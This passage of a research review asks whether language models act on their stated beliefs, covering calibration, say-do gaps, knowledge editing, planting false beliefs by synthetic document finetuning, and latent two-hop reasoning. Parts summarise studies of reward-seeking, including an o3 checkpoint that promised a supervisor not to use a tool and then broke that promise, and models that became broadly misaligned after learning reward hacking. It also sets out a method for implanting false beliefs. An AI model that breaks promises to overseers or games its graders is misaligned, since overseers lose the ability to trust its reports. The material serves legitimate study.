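The newest models in those three tests date from 2025. Smolin's tests included GPT-5.6 and GLM-5, and they also avoided the problem with market odds. Each model considered 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the secret werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision.

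The decision prompts put the same choice in three ways. In one version, the model should act if the probability is above a third. In another, missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm. In the last, the model can take a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. If the event has probability p, the bet is worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, so it is worth taking when p exceeds a third. The payoffs give no information about the patient, so the model has no reason to revise its belief.

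Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would bet than before they would act in the other versions. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models, whose answers to the probability questions also predicted their decisions well. Current frontier models therefore seem to act on their beliefs in simple, one-off decisions much more reliably than the betting test suggests.

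Even a good stated probability can leave out some of what a model has inferred about a patient. If it left nothing out, also knowing the model's decision wouldn't help to predict the true diagnosis. Yamin and colleagues found that adding the decision reduced the average prediction error by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, though the DeepSeek figure could be due to chance, and by 15% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout.

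There is also evidence that models use their confidence when deciding whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to decline. Confidence in the first round strongly predicted whether a model declined in the second, with an effect about ten times as large as those of the other predictors they tested. They then altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, which declined less often when they raised its confidence and more often when they lowered it.

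That intervention is less conclusive than it sounds because the researchers chose the direction to push in by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred answering over declining with questions where it didn't. Pushing in that direction was therefore likely to affect declining, whatever other effects it had. They also excluded a Llama model that declined only 4% of the time. Still, the first result suggests that models can act on low confidence when declining is one of the listed options.

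Newer models can still act against a judgement they would make if asked. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 frontier models questions that nobody can reliably answer in advance, such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. The models could give a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome is unpredictable. They gave a probability 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, and 54.0% of the time when the question came with a panel of market indicators. The probabilities they gave barely changed. In a related experiment, a panel of invented figures had about the same effect as a real one. Most of the effect came from three models, while seven either never gave a probability or gave one regardless of the panel.

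Giving a probability can be reasonable, such as telling a client "about 51%", and with the panel only 7.5% of responses gave a figure at least 15 points from 50%. When Aggarwal had the models judge whether a question was predictable before choosing what to do, they judged it unpredictable 90% of the time and gave a probability in only 0.4% of those cases. The models could make this judgement and act on it, but often did so only when prompted.

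### Saying and doing

Most everyday beliefs don't come with payoffs. *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests such beliefs with 1,225 pairs of two-option questions. One question in each pair asks for an opinion, a value or a piece of economic theory, and the other asks what the model would do in a particular situation. For example, a model says whether children should learn to compete or to cooperate, then, as a summer camp counsellor, chooses between an individual obstacle race and a team challenge. The score is the share of pairs with matching answers, and guessing would give 50%.

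| Model | Opinions | Ethical values | Other values | Economic theory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 84% | 67% | 79% | 76% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 76% | 84% | 69% | 64% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68% | 77% | 62% | 58% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 72% | 73% | 68% | 52% | 66% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 56% | 51% | 45% | 45% | 49% |

The economics questions come closest to testing whether a model applies a rule it has stated. In one pair, the model first completes the statement that GDP counts only final goods and services. It then works out how much to count towards GDP when a carmaker buys $400 of tyres and a $500 CD player, fits them and sells the car for $20,000. The answer is $20,000, because the price of the car already includes the parts. The smaller models did little better than chance on these pairs, or worse.

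A mismatch is less clearly a failure for opinions and values. The benchmark does not check whether a model accepts that its opinion requires the matching action. A model could hold that all children should finish school before they start work and still advise a struggling student to consider vocational training. One question is whether making your parents proud has been a main goal in your life. A language model can reasonably answer no, then play a young professional who takes a job to please their parents.

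Xu and colleagues also trained several small open models to reverse their original answers to only one kind of question. The trained answers mostly changed. Answers to the paired questions changed much less, and many of those that did change moved away from the trained view. The researchers suggest that models store the knowledge behind words and deeds separately. It is also possible that the models learned only which option to choose on a particular question, without changing the underlying opinion.

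Mistral's consistency reached 86% when its training data included generated situations that matched each opinion, compared with 74% for paraphrases of the question and 71% for simple repetition. Asking models to explain the belief behind their choice before making it had little effect. GPT-4's consistency rose from 76% to 79%, while two of the smaller models became slightly less consistent.

The paper's claim that assistant training makes inconsistency worse depends on the measure. In three of its five comparisons, the assistant-trained model gave matching answers more often than the base model. The decline appears in a different measure, which compares the probabilities a model gives to the options. On that measure, a base model that has no view and is split evenly on both questions gets a perfect score.

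### Acting as someone else

Researchers sometimes use language models to simulate people in social science experiments. This only works if the characters behave as the model believes such people would. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they do, using the Trust Game. In this game, a player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a partner, who receives triple that amount and decides how much to return. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B how traits such as age and political views affect trust. Each model then played 50 invented characters.

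The models' stated rankings of groups by trust only moderately matched the amounts sent. The median rank correlation across nine traits was 0.80 for Gemma and Llama 8B and 0.49 for Llama 70B. Describing the game before asking for the rankings reduced the median to 0.40 for both Gemma and Llama 8B. These medians are rough, since a trait with two values, such as whether someone is a US citizen, can only have a correlation of 1 or −1. When asked for dollar amounts instead of rankings, the models greatly exaggerated the effect of personality.

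The researchers then put each model's own stated beliefs in the prompt, which resembles the ceiling condition. The correlation rose to 1.00 for Llama 8B and 0.80 for Llama 70B, but fell from 0.40 to about zero for Gemma, so a failure to recall its beliefs can't fully explain Gemma's inconsistency. When the researchers supplied altered beliefs, none of the models followed them closely, with correlations from −0.14 to 0.40. So a researcher who tells a model to assume that older people are more generous can't count on older characters sending more.

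A claim about averages doesn't determine what any one character should do, and each character plays separately. Mannekote and colleagues therefore also had the models predict a single character's choices over several rounds, against a partner that always returned a fixed sum if it could. The predictions mostly became less accurate for later rounds.

### Defining a concept and using it

A definition is a general rule, and applying it to an example takes an inference much like modus ponens. If a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables, a poem with a different pattern isn't a haiku. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, write their own, and edit examples to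 make them fit or not fit the concept.

After giving a correct definition, the models failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They misclassified about 28% of the examples, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 because it doubles the raw error rate so that guessing scores 1. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

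Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding" for cases where a model can define a concept but fails to apply it. The name refers to the fake villages that supposedly impressed Catherine the Great. They argue that exams work for people because human misunderstandings are predictable. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will give the wrong definition and make the same mistake in every poem. If a model can define a haiku correctly and still write ones with the wrong syllable counts, a correct definition is much weaker evidence that it understands the concept.

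However, people also define concepts they can't reliably apply. Many psychology students could define the sunk cost fallacy and still disagree about whether a Reddit post shows it, and the psychology classification task required roughly that judgment. The researchers judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the models' mistakes, but they didn't give people the same test. Writing a rhyme also requires skill with sounds, not just knowledge of the rule. Putting the definition in the prompt would help show whether a model forgot the rule or couldn't apply it.

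Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether the models agreed with themselves. They had each model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether what it had written was an example of that concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 only 2%, but DeepSeek-R1 was about as bad as the others at applying the concepts. It may have interpreted the concepts consistently but not as the experts did, which is a different problem from ignoring its own definitions.

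The paper also describes an automated test in which a model writes a correct answer and a slightly incorrect one to its own question, then grades them. The average failure rate was 0.62 on the same doubled scale. The researchers call this result a lower bound on misunderstanding, but that seems too strong. If a model tries to write a wrong answer, accidentally writes a right one and grades it as right, the test still counts that as a failure.

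### Moore's paradox

"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, since it often rains without our knowing, but it is absurd to say. The philosopher G. E. Moore explained this by saying that when we assert something, we imply that we believe it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models recognise this and whether they do so by reasoning about the speaker. Eleven were open models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and the other was Claude Haiku 5.5.

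The models mostly recognised the oddity. When a character called Robin said such a sentence, they judged that it made sense less often than an ordinary sentence and more often than a flat contradiction, as people do. Rewording it made little difference, but changing what Robin was doing had a larger effect. In one version, she read "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and added "but I don't believe that" as her own comment. Reading aloud doesn't commit her to the claim, and acceptance rose by 53 percentage points when the models wrote out their reasoning and 40 when they didn't. The same setting raised acceptance of an ordinary sentence by only 6 and 15 points respectively.

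Zheng and colleagues then compared each model's judgements as a speaker and as a listener. They described 12 situations and asked how likely Robin was to say each of four things: p, not p, that she didn't know, and the paradoxical sentence. Separately, they told the model what Robin had said and asked how likely each situation was. A consistent model, told that Robin said the paradoxical sentence, should consider only the situations in which it judges that she might say it.

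The models' judgements as speakers and as listeners often disagreed. Suppose Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but believes that it isn't. As speakers, most of the models had her say that it wasn't safe, and ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe that it is". As listeners, many took that same sentence as a sign that she might be in this situation. Without written reasoning, models acting as listeners accepted 2% to 34% of the situations they had ruled out as speakers, depending on the model family. With reasoning, they accepted 27% to 58%. The speaker and listener judgements matched in every situation for only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

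The researchers conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and don't derive it from what a speaker must believe. The written reasoning supports this to some extent, since Haiku and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of it. But some of the mismatch may come from the method. The researchers converted ratings from 0 to 10 into yes-or-no judgements. Also, once Robin has said the sentence, a listener has to find some explanation for it, however unlikely she was to say it. The walkway is a natural choice because the sentence would be literally true there. Written reasoning may make the mismatch worse by giving the model more time to think of a situation in which the sentence makes sense.

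## Testing with beliefs planted by training

A model that leaves the Louvre out of a Tuesday plan may not have inferred this from the museum being closed on Tuesdays. Travel guides tell readers not to go there on a Tuesday, so the model could have learned that advice directly. An outside tester can't search a commercial model's training text to check.

Planting a new belief avoids this problem. Suppose researchers train a model to believe that the Louvre closes on Thursdays. No guide lists this closure, so if the model starts leaving the museum out of Thursday plans, the training must be responsible. Because the researchers know when the model acquired the belief, they can send it the same requests before and after training. The baseline is how often the untrained copy leaves the museum out. With a natural belief, the control request had to name a different day, but here the request stays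 the same and only the belief changes.

Training can alter a model in unintended ways, and a planted belief may not behave like one the model learned in the ordinary way. After training, the tester still has to run the premise check on both p and the conditional.

### Editing the weights directly

One widely used approach to knowledge editing rewrites a small part of the network. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, describe the usual procedure, which treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Lionel Messi", "plays for" and "FC Barcelona". To change the object to "Inter Miami", an editor takes four steps:

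1. Find where the model recalls the fact. The editor runs the model on a prompt about Messi and records its internal activity, then runs it again with random noise added to Messi's name, which usually destroys the right answer. The editor repeats the noisy run many times, restoring the original activity at a different place each time. The places where this brings the answer back are the ones that matter. They are mostly in the early to middle layers, at the last token of the name.
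2. Read off the key. In these layers, a matrix of weights W turns an input vector k, which stands for Messi, into an output vector v, which carries what the model recalls about him. So Wk = v.
3. Find a new output v* that makes "Inter Miami" as probable as possible after "Lionel Messi plays for".
4. Calculate a change Δ to the weights so that (W + Δ)k ≈ v*, and add it.

Step 3 rewards the model only for naming the new club. If the edited model also changes its answer about which league Messi plays in, that is because other parts of the network derive the league from the club.

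The model uses the same matrix for other facts, so an edit can change those too. Let k′ be the key for another fact, and let a = (k′ · k) / (k · k), which measures how far k′ points in the same direction as k. In the simplest kind of edit, the output for k′ shifts by a times the shift intended for Messi, so if a is 0.3, it shifts by 30% of that amount. AlphaEdit, a newer editor, limits this by allowing only changes that keep the outputs for a sample of other keys the same.

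### How far an edit spreads

Researchers who edited models at first checked little more than whether the model stated the new fact. Two benchmarks from 2023 test more than this. RippleEdits, by Roi Cohen and colleagues, tests whether an edit also changes the facts that follow from it and leaves unrelated facts about the same subject unchanged. After the Messi edit, the model should change its answer about his league but not about his nationality. MQuAKE, by Zhong and colleagues, contains questions that require a chain of facts, such as which country Messi's club plays in. Most chains combine an edited fact with unedited ones, much as a use-rate item can combine a planted p with a conditional the model already accepts.

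The results have been poor. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five typical editors on RippleEdits. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did, and the edits disturbed 64.7% of the related facts that should have stayed the same. A fact counts as disturbed only if the model had it right before the edit, but the percentage is out of all the facts that should have stayed the same, so if the model had some of them wrong to begin with, the edits disturbed an even larger share of those it had right. Edits disturbed neighbouring facts more when their keys were close to the edited fact's key, as the arithmetic above would suggest.

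These figures come from GPT-J, a small, old model with 6 billion parameters. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, Singh (2026) compared several methods on GPT-J and a newer model, using the same 100 edits for each. In the first row, the model is unchanged and the new fact is in the prompt. INLAY, Singh's method, stores the edits in a table outside the model and raises the probability of the stored answer when an entry seems to apply. WISE stores the edits in a separate set of weights.

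| Method | GPT-J 6B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| New fact retrieved into the prompt | 0.396 | 0.438 |
| WISE | 0.343 | 0.142 |
| INLAY | 0.225 | 0.287 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.141 | 0.168 |
| ROME, an early weight editor | 0.131 | 0.145 |
| No edit | 0.074 | 0.152 |

Retrieval works much like the ceiling condition, and the unedited model is a rough baseline. Normalized against these, AlphaEdit's score is about 0.21 on GPT-J and 0.06 on Qwen, and ROME left Qwen slightly worse than no edit. With so few edits, the small differences near the bottom of the table mean little. Even at the ceiling, with the new fact in the prompt, the models got most of the test wrong, so some of the errors come from the questions, the marking or the models' general ability.

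Scores clearly depend on the marking. AlphaEdit got 66.8% of the consequences right in Huang and colleagues' test and scored 0.14 in Singh's, on the same model and benchmark. Both results are hard to interpret without knowing which items the researchers used and how they marked the answers.

Singh also found that some popular benchmarks, including a version of MQuAKE, can't reward a model for leaving a fact unchanged. Every question asks for the answer after an edit, so an editor that applied every edit everywhere would lose no points. None of the 1,689 questions required ignoring the stored edit to get the right answer. A use-rate test built the same way would give full marks to a model that applied a belief where it wasn't relevant, such as one that avoided the Louvre every day of the week.

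Two scoring errors are easy to make here. The first is to score the unedited model unknowingly. Singh reports that one setting in a common editing program causes this by restoring the original weights before the tester asks any questions. A premise check would catch the error. The second is to feed the model the edited answer and measure how well it predicts each token. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models which reason about images could score nearly 100% this way and still reject the edit when they wrote freely. In one example, the edit labelled a picture of a Mexican university library as an Oxford college, but the model correctly identified the library in its written reasoning and rejected the edit. Scores from the two methods differed by up to 99 percentage points.

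### Training on invented documents

Synthetic document finetuning teaches a fact the way models learn most things, by having them read about it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted facts in this way:

1. They wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact is true, with background, supporting reasoning and possible implications.
2. A language model listed kinds of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, thought up particular documents of each kind, wrote them, and revised them once.
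3. They put a special tag at the start of each document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the trained model tended to bring up the planted fact in answers to unrelated questions.
4. They trained the model to predict the next token of all this text, except for the tag.

Each fact took 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, or 20 million tokens, which cost roughly $80 to generate with a small Claude model.

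The researchers planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the facts into four groups by how plausible the model was likely to find them.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
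| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |

The researchers compared the documents with two alternatives. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive sets of instructions asserting the fact and kept the one that worked best. For direct weight editing, they broke the description of the imaginary world into single sentences and ran AlphaEdit on each.

### Whether the models used what they had learned

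Three of the tests come close to measuring a use rate. One planted falsehood, for example, was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the true figure is 350°F. In one test, the model does a practical task, such as writing the code for a smart oven. In another, it answers a question about something the fact would affect, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries. In the third, it makes a rough estimate, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, since hotter ovens presumably wear out sooner. Claude judged whether each answer better fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out answers that didn't clearly fit either.

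Models trained on the documents mostly acted on the planted fact in practical tasks, except when it was one of the egregious falsehoods. The fact also affected their answers to questions about its implications and their estimates. The planted law of gravity even changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Prompting also did well on all three tests. AlphaEdit did badly, often planting one aspect of a fact without the rest.

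Results on events from after the training data ended are weak evidence for any method. The researchers picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and planted the claim that these events hadn't happened. The unedited model already had a high baseline rate of giving that answer.

Prompting and training on documents differed much more when someone challenged the model. One planted falsehood was that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022, when they had rejected it. The researchers told the models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. The model trained on documents still said that the amendment passed, while the prompted model said that voters had defeated it. In four-turn debates, Claude pointed out contradictions in the planted story. Models trained on documents mostly defended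 the story and sometimes tried to persuade Claude, while prompted models often conceded. AlphaEdit's changes also failed when challenged.

More reasoning did little to change the models' planted beliefs. Even when Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model trained to believe six false facts, was told to examine its knowledge critically and at length, it changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Evidence was more effective, and the trained models often accepted the truth when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of it. But an unedited model was about as likely to accept a detailed account of the falsehood, so this is better evidence about how far models trust search results than about the planted beliefs.

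*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested a compromise, in which training on a few hundred documents per fact teaches a model to believe whatever facts its prompt lists. The paper reports that this works better than prompting the original model, but the beliefs still don't resist push-back as well as those from ordinary document training.

Slocum and colleagues also used probes to look inside the network. A probe trained on general knowledge classified most of the planted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false, whether the falsehood came from documents or from a prompt. A stricter probe was trained on planted falsehoods, planted truths and ordinary facts, then had to identify falsehoods on a subject it hadn't seen. It caught most of them, but missed those that documents had planted about events after the training data ended, and three of the five that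 documents had planted about earlier events. Detecting a falsehood this way doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieved it, because the probe seems to have relied partly on words of surprise, which the invented documents used more often than ordinary web pages do.

### The inverse-cube law

One of the egregious falsehoods, an inverse-cube law of gravity, produced a result that is hard to describe as either belief or disbelief. Under this law, doubling the distance between two objects cuts the gravity between them to an eighth, instead of a quarter as under Newton's law. The trained model used the inverse-cube law when it solved physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues showed it a text that asserted the law and asked what was false, it correctly identified the law as false.

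The prompt's wording may be partly responsible. In the researchers' example, it says that a different model with some false beliefs wrote the text and asks what exactly is wrong with it, which gives a reader reason to doubt the text. But the model with the false belief about Kansas received the same prompt. It objected to a minor detail about when an abortion ban took effect, then repeated that the amendment had passed.

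The difference probably arises because the model had already learned the inverse-square law very well. Training on the documents seems to have added a second law without removing the first, and the kind of question determined which one the model used. This looks like fragmented belief, which a tester could check by giving the model the same critique prompt with a text that states the inverse-*square* law. If the model calls that law false too, it is following the prompt's suggestion that something must be wrong. If it finds no fault with the law, the request for a critique is bringing back the old belief.

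This matters for the use rate because the model could pass a premise check of plain questions about gravity and then go back to the inverse-square law in the target context. Asking about p in a copy of the target conversation would show whether the model still believed p there.

It isn't clear what a model that believed gravity follows an inverse-cube law should conclude. Under that law, a small nudge would send a planet on a circular orbit spiralling into the Sun or off into space. A model that inferred this would have good reason to reject the law, since the Earth is still here. Slocum and colleagues were aware of this difficulty, and wrote detailed descriptions of the imaginary worlds partly to settle questions such as whether the length of the year would change. But settling these questions in the descriptions gives the model the answers.

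### When the documents contain the consequences

The main weakness of the use tests is that the documents are based on descriptions that include the fact's implications, so a model may have been trained on the same consequence that the tester hopes it will infer.

One of the 24 falsehoods, that financial traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence, shows how close a practical task can be to the training documents. The description of the imaginary world adds that high-frequency trading firms now build this effect into their algorithms, and that one fund's predictions improved by 23% as a result. One of the practical tasks asks the model to improve a high-frequency trading algorithm and mentions that traders seem to cluster their orders around certain percentages. The trained model proposed building in the Fibonacci effect. It didn't have to work this out,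 because the documents describe firms doing more or less the same thing.

Another test asks for the tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology with finance. This question is further from the content of the training documents, but the answers are harder to interpret. In the sample transcripts, the model trained on documents estimated $66 million, the prompted model $23 million and the AlphaEdit model $23.4 million. The prompted model cited the Fibonacci effect as a reason for the programmes' popularity, while the AlphaEdit model never mentioned it and gave almost the same estimate. A judge looking for mentions of the planted fact could therefore credit the prompted model with using it, although there is no sign that it affected the estimate. Each figure comes from a single answer, and a proper test would compare the average estimate over many runs before and after planting.

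The best evidence that the models do more than repeat what they read is the effect of variety in the documents. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. Variety made little difference to direct questions about the fact, but it greatly improved results on practical tasks, implications and estimates. The researchers think varied documents force the model to integrate the fact with the rest of its knowledge. They may be right, but varied documents also mention more consequences, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

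To do that, a tester has to keep some consequences out of the documents. For the belief that the Louvre closes on Thursdays, the steps could be:

1. Before generating anything, list consequences that follow from p by conditionals the model already accepts. Reserve some for the test, such as that visitors can't see the *Mona Lisa* on a Thursday.
2. Forbid the document writer to mention the reserved consequences or anything close to them. Search the finished documents for keywords, have a second model flag any that state or imply a reserved consequence, and delete those.
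3. Train one copy of the model on what remains. Train a second copy on the same documents with "Thursday" changed to "Wednesday".
4. Run the premise check on both copies. Each should affirm its own closing day and still accept the conditionals.
5. Send both copies the same requests for Wednesday and Thursday plans. Each copy should avoid the museum only on its own closing day.

The conditional should come from the model's original training. Planting it as well would make the test much harder, because models often fail to combine two newly trained facts without written reasoning.

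The tester should then report results for the reserved consequences separately from results for the ones the documents stated. Suppose the baseline rate is 10%, the ceiling is 90%, and the trained copy acts in line with 70% of the stated consequences and 34% of the reserved ones. The normalized scores are 60/80 = 0.75 and 24/80 = 0.3. Only the second score is evidence of inference, and averaging the two would hide the difference between them.

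Keeping a belief's consequences out of the training documents may well make a model use the belief less. Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* that models often recall a planted fact perfectly when asked about it, but don't change their behaviour on other tasks. Their most effective remedies made the training documents more similar to the test. For example, if the test involves rewriting a program in TypeScript, they suggest documents about what regulators require for such rewrites. They also put the prompts from the test at the top of the training documents. This suits researchers who need a model to act on a belief so that they can study something else, but not those measuring whether a model applies its beliefs in new settings, because the documents already cover the setting being tested.

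Their practical advice is still useful for a test with reserved consequences. They have a model screen the documents for unwanted implications, and they give the document writer a list of things to leave out, which they started after finding that the name "Sarah Chen" occurred 439,000 times in their documents. They also warn that the training does some damage. One model ended 2% to 10% of its replies in gibberish, and scores on general tests of ability fell. A tester should therefore measure the ceiling rate on the trained copy as well as on the original.

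### Opposed beliefs about graders and users

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve models on tasks such as programming. A program called a grader scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this training leaves a model trying to do what the grader rewards even when its users or developers want something else. The experiment is also one of the best tests of whether a planted belief guides behaviour.

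Their documents describe what graders, users or OpenAI's leadership prefer, but never how a model responds. A document might say that graders give higher marks to programs that put text in double quotation marks. If the trained model then switches to double quotation marks, it isn't copying an example from the documents.

The researchers first planted one preference at a time, but this didn't reveal whom a model was trying to please. When they tried it on models they had trained to please a particular party, the models changed their style about equally whichever party the documents described. The models' written reasoning showed why. One model that aimed to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, reasonably concluded that the leadership must want to obey the law, and adopted the style.

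They therefore planted two opposed preferences at once. One copy of the model learned that graders prefer double quotation marks and developers prefer single ones, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is

(rate of double quotation marks in the first copy) − (rate in the second copy).

A positive gap means the model favours the grader, and a negative gap means it favours the developers. The method mostly gave the right answer for models trained to please a known party. On short programming tasks, for instance, a model trained to please graders favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. The exception was a model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

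Højmark and colleagues then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish the job without the tool. One copy of the model had been trained on text saying that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other on text saying the opposite.

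| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when graders reward finishing | Broke it when graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended heavily on its beliefs about graders. In one transcript, it recalled a passage from the documents about the leadership's insistence on honesty, reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, and then made the promise and broke it.

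The 87% is close to how often the late version broke the promise before it read any documents. Learning that graders reward finishing therefore changed its behavior little, perhaps because the model already assumed this, and nearly all of the effect came from the copy that learned the opposite. The documents for this task also resemble the test more than the programming style documents do, since they describe jobs blocked by a rule and say whether graders reward secretly breaking it. That resemblance can't easily explain why the gap grew during training, because both versions read the same documents. The late version might have absorbed them better, but the researchers checked this for the style results and didn't think it explained the change there.

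A large gap in either direction shows that a model used the planted beliefs, but a small gap is ambiguous. "If graders prefer double quotation marks, use them" is a good rule only for a model that tries to please graders. A model that gives both parties' preferences equal weight, or no weight, has no reason to change its style. The model may also have failed to recall the documents. Højmark and colleagues found that recall was low in some of their tasks, even though they had left out the tag and the web pages to make the planted facts easier to recall. A tester who wants a use rate should first ask the model what it would do if a grader preferred a given style, and keep only the items where it says it would comply.

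A planted belief can also fail to affect what a model learns later. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) planted in models the belief that reward hacking is acceptable, then used reinforcement learning to teach them to do it. Earlier work had found that models that learn to reward hack can start misbehaving in unrelated ways, and that telling them during training that hacking is fine prevents this. Jose and Stastny hoped that a planted belief would have the same effect. The models spoke favourably of reward hacking but still became broadly misaligned. Telling models during training that hacking is fine prevented this, as it had in the earlier work.

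This shows that a planted view can change what models say without having the expected effect elsewhere, though it isn't quite a failure of modus ponens, since nobody asked the models to draw a conclusion. Jose and Stastny found that documents could steer later learning predictably when they created a new association, but less reliably when they had to override an old one, such as the link between reward hacking and bad behaviour. There was much the same problem with the inverse-cube law. For a clean test, it is probably best to plant facts on which the model has no firm view, such as the closing day of an invented museum.

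## Testing whether separately learned facts combine without written reasoning

A model that may write before it answers can recall p and the conditional one at a time and combine them in writing. If it must answer immediately, it has to combine them internally, through latent inference. A test has to specify whether the model may write first, because the same model can succeed under one condition and fail completely under the other.

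### Russ, Hay and Showing

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 triplets, each with a person, that person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. In one triplet, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. The two-step question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

For 450 triplets, the training data contained the two single facts and the two-step question, answered once with reasoning and once with only the city. The researchers meant these examples to teach the general skill of combining facts. For the other 243 triplets, the data contained only the single facts, and the researchers saved the two-step questions for the test. They wrote each question and answer in 30 ways, for a total of 68,580 training examples.

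The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on this data. All four recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the new two-step questions when they could reason step by step. When they had to name the city immediately, they did no better than chance. The researchers also checked the probabilities in the two open models, since a model might have partly learned an answer without getting it right. The right city was no more probable than a city taken from another test question.

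To prevent written reasoning, Balesni and colleagues told the models to give only the answer, rejected answers that mentioned the spouse, and limited the open models to valid answers.

### Why the order of the layers matters

One possible cause is the order in which a transformer looks things up. The network is a stack of layers, and information passes through them once, from first to last. Each fact seems to sit mostly in a few neighbouring layers, as the work on knowledge editing suggests. In a network with 32 layers, this could go as follows:

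1. Suppose Hay's birthplace sits around layer 20 and Russ's marriage around layer 10. At layer 10, the network works out that Russ's spouse is Hay. At layer 20, it uses Hay to find Showing, and the answer comes out right.
2. Now suppose the two facts are the other way round. At layer 10, where the birthplace sits, the network hasn't yet worked out that the question is about Hay, so it has nothing to look up.
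3. At layer 20 it finds Hay, but the birthplace is ten layers back and the network can't return to it.

Written reasoning avoids the problem because once the model has written "Hay", the word enters at the first layer and then passes through layer 10.

Layer order can't be the whole explanation, though. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and the models should have answered about half the questions. Balesni and colleagues also tried to force the right order in Llama. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the marriages, then only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, then all the layers on two-step questions, and ran this cycle twice. The model still couldn't answer new questions without written reasoning.

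In another attempt, they rewarded the network for representing Hay internally as soon as it read "Russ's spouse". It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

### What made the facts combine

Three other changes did help. In the first, the two facts about a triplet always appeared in the same training document. This is weak evidence of inference, because if Russ and Showing keep occurring together, training can link them directly, without Hay. Inserting details about the couple's height and love of climbing between the two facts had little effect on accuracy. Inserting facts about three other triplets lowered it, and inserting facts about ten others reduced it to chance.

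In the second, the researchers put the facts in the prompt, mixed with facts about ten other triplets. Llama could then answer some questions without extra training.

In the third and most informative change, the researchers taught Llama one new fact, such as that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, and relied on what it already knew about Scala. They used 17 sets of about 20 new facts. Llama recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, and answered about 20% of the two-step questions correctly without written reasoning. Presumably it can't combine facts it can't recall, so it succeeded on very roughly 20/65 ≈ 31% of the questions for which it recalled both facts. No training text could have linked the fictional person to Scala's creator, so the model must have combined the facts itself.

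This supports pairing a planted p with a conditional the model already accepts. Balesni and colleagues couldn't explain why one familiar fact helps so much, but later experiments suggest a reason.

### One name in two roles

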